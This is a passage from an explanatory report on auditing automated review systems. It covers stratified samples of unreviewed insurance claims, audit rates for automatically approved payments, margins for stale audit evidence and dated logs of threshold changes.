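number of claims × √(error rate × (1 − error rate))

For the office that reviews only band E, this means checking about 390 claims from A, 256 from B, 196 from C and 157 from D. Each claim from A then stands for about 154 others, and each from D for 38. The interval narrows to between 2.8% and 4.7%. A simple random sample would need about 1,420 checks to be as precise. The office needs rough error rates to start with, which Tang and colleagues take from a small pilot sample. In their simulations, the method helped when missed cases were concentrated in some risk groups, but made little difference when the risk score was a poor guide.

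Auditing can also make up for the work it takes by showing where review is unnecessary. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) simulated audits on records of online payments. Software could approve a group of payments without review only if past random audits showed with high confidence that less than 2% were fraudulent. Analysts reviewed all other payments.

| Share of payments audited at random | Share of payments a person reviewed, including audits |
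|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

An audit rate of 5% gave too little evidence to let the software handle more payments alone. Above 10%, the audits took more work than they saved. The best rate differed for other kinds of transaction.

Audit results also go out of date, particularly when fraudsters change their methods. Deng proves that past audits cannot guarantee today's error rate without some assumption about how fast it can change. Deng's method therefore adds a margin to the estimated fraud rate for each day since the evidence was collected. With a daily margin of 1% of the fraud limit, the share of payments the software could handle alone fell from 84.4% to 53.0%.

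### A dated log of threshold changes

All of these calculations require knowing which threshold applied to each case. Suppose the claims office reviews bands C to E for the first half of a month and only band E for the second half. Reviewers override 1,425 of 10,000 claims in the first half and 600 of 2,000 in the second, so the override rate for the whole month is 16.9%. Monthly reports would show rates of 14.25%, 16.9% and 30% for the months before, during and after the change, as if the software were steadily getting worse. With a dated log of thresholds, the office could see that the rate jumped on the day the threshold moved and stayed level before and after.

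Deng's example decision record contains most of what such a log needs. For one day, it gives the score below which the software could approve payments alone (0.0373), the evidence for that threshold (6,643 audits with 85 errors, on average 15 days old) and the resulting workload (490 payments for analysts and 308 audits, out of 3,267 payments). An organisation should add the software version, when the threshold changed, who or what changed it, and why. If a program moves the threshold automatically, as in the method of Gibbs and colleagues, it can also write each entry. The organisation should also keep each case's original score so that the office can later sort old claims into the same bands.

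The log also has to record how many cases nobody reviewed, because the weights depend on that number. In the Deal Genius case, the count of unreviewed documents grew from 590,706 in March to 662,502 in June, and the company didn't explain why. The same two relevant documents in the sample imply about 490 missed documents with the first count and about 550 with the second. If the claims office audited 500 unreviewed claims from each half of its month, each audited claim would represent 80 claims in the first half and 96 in the second.
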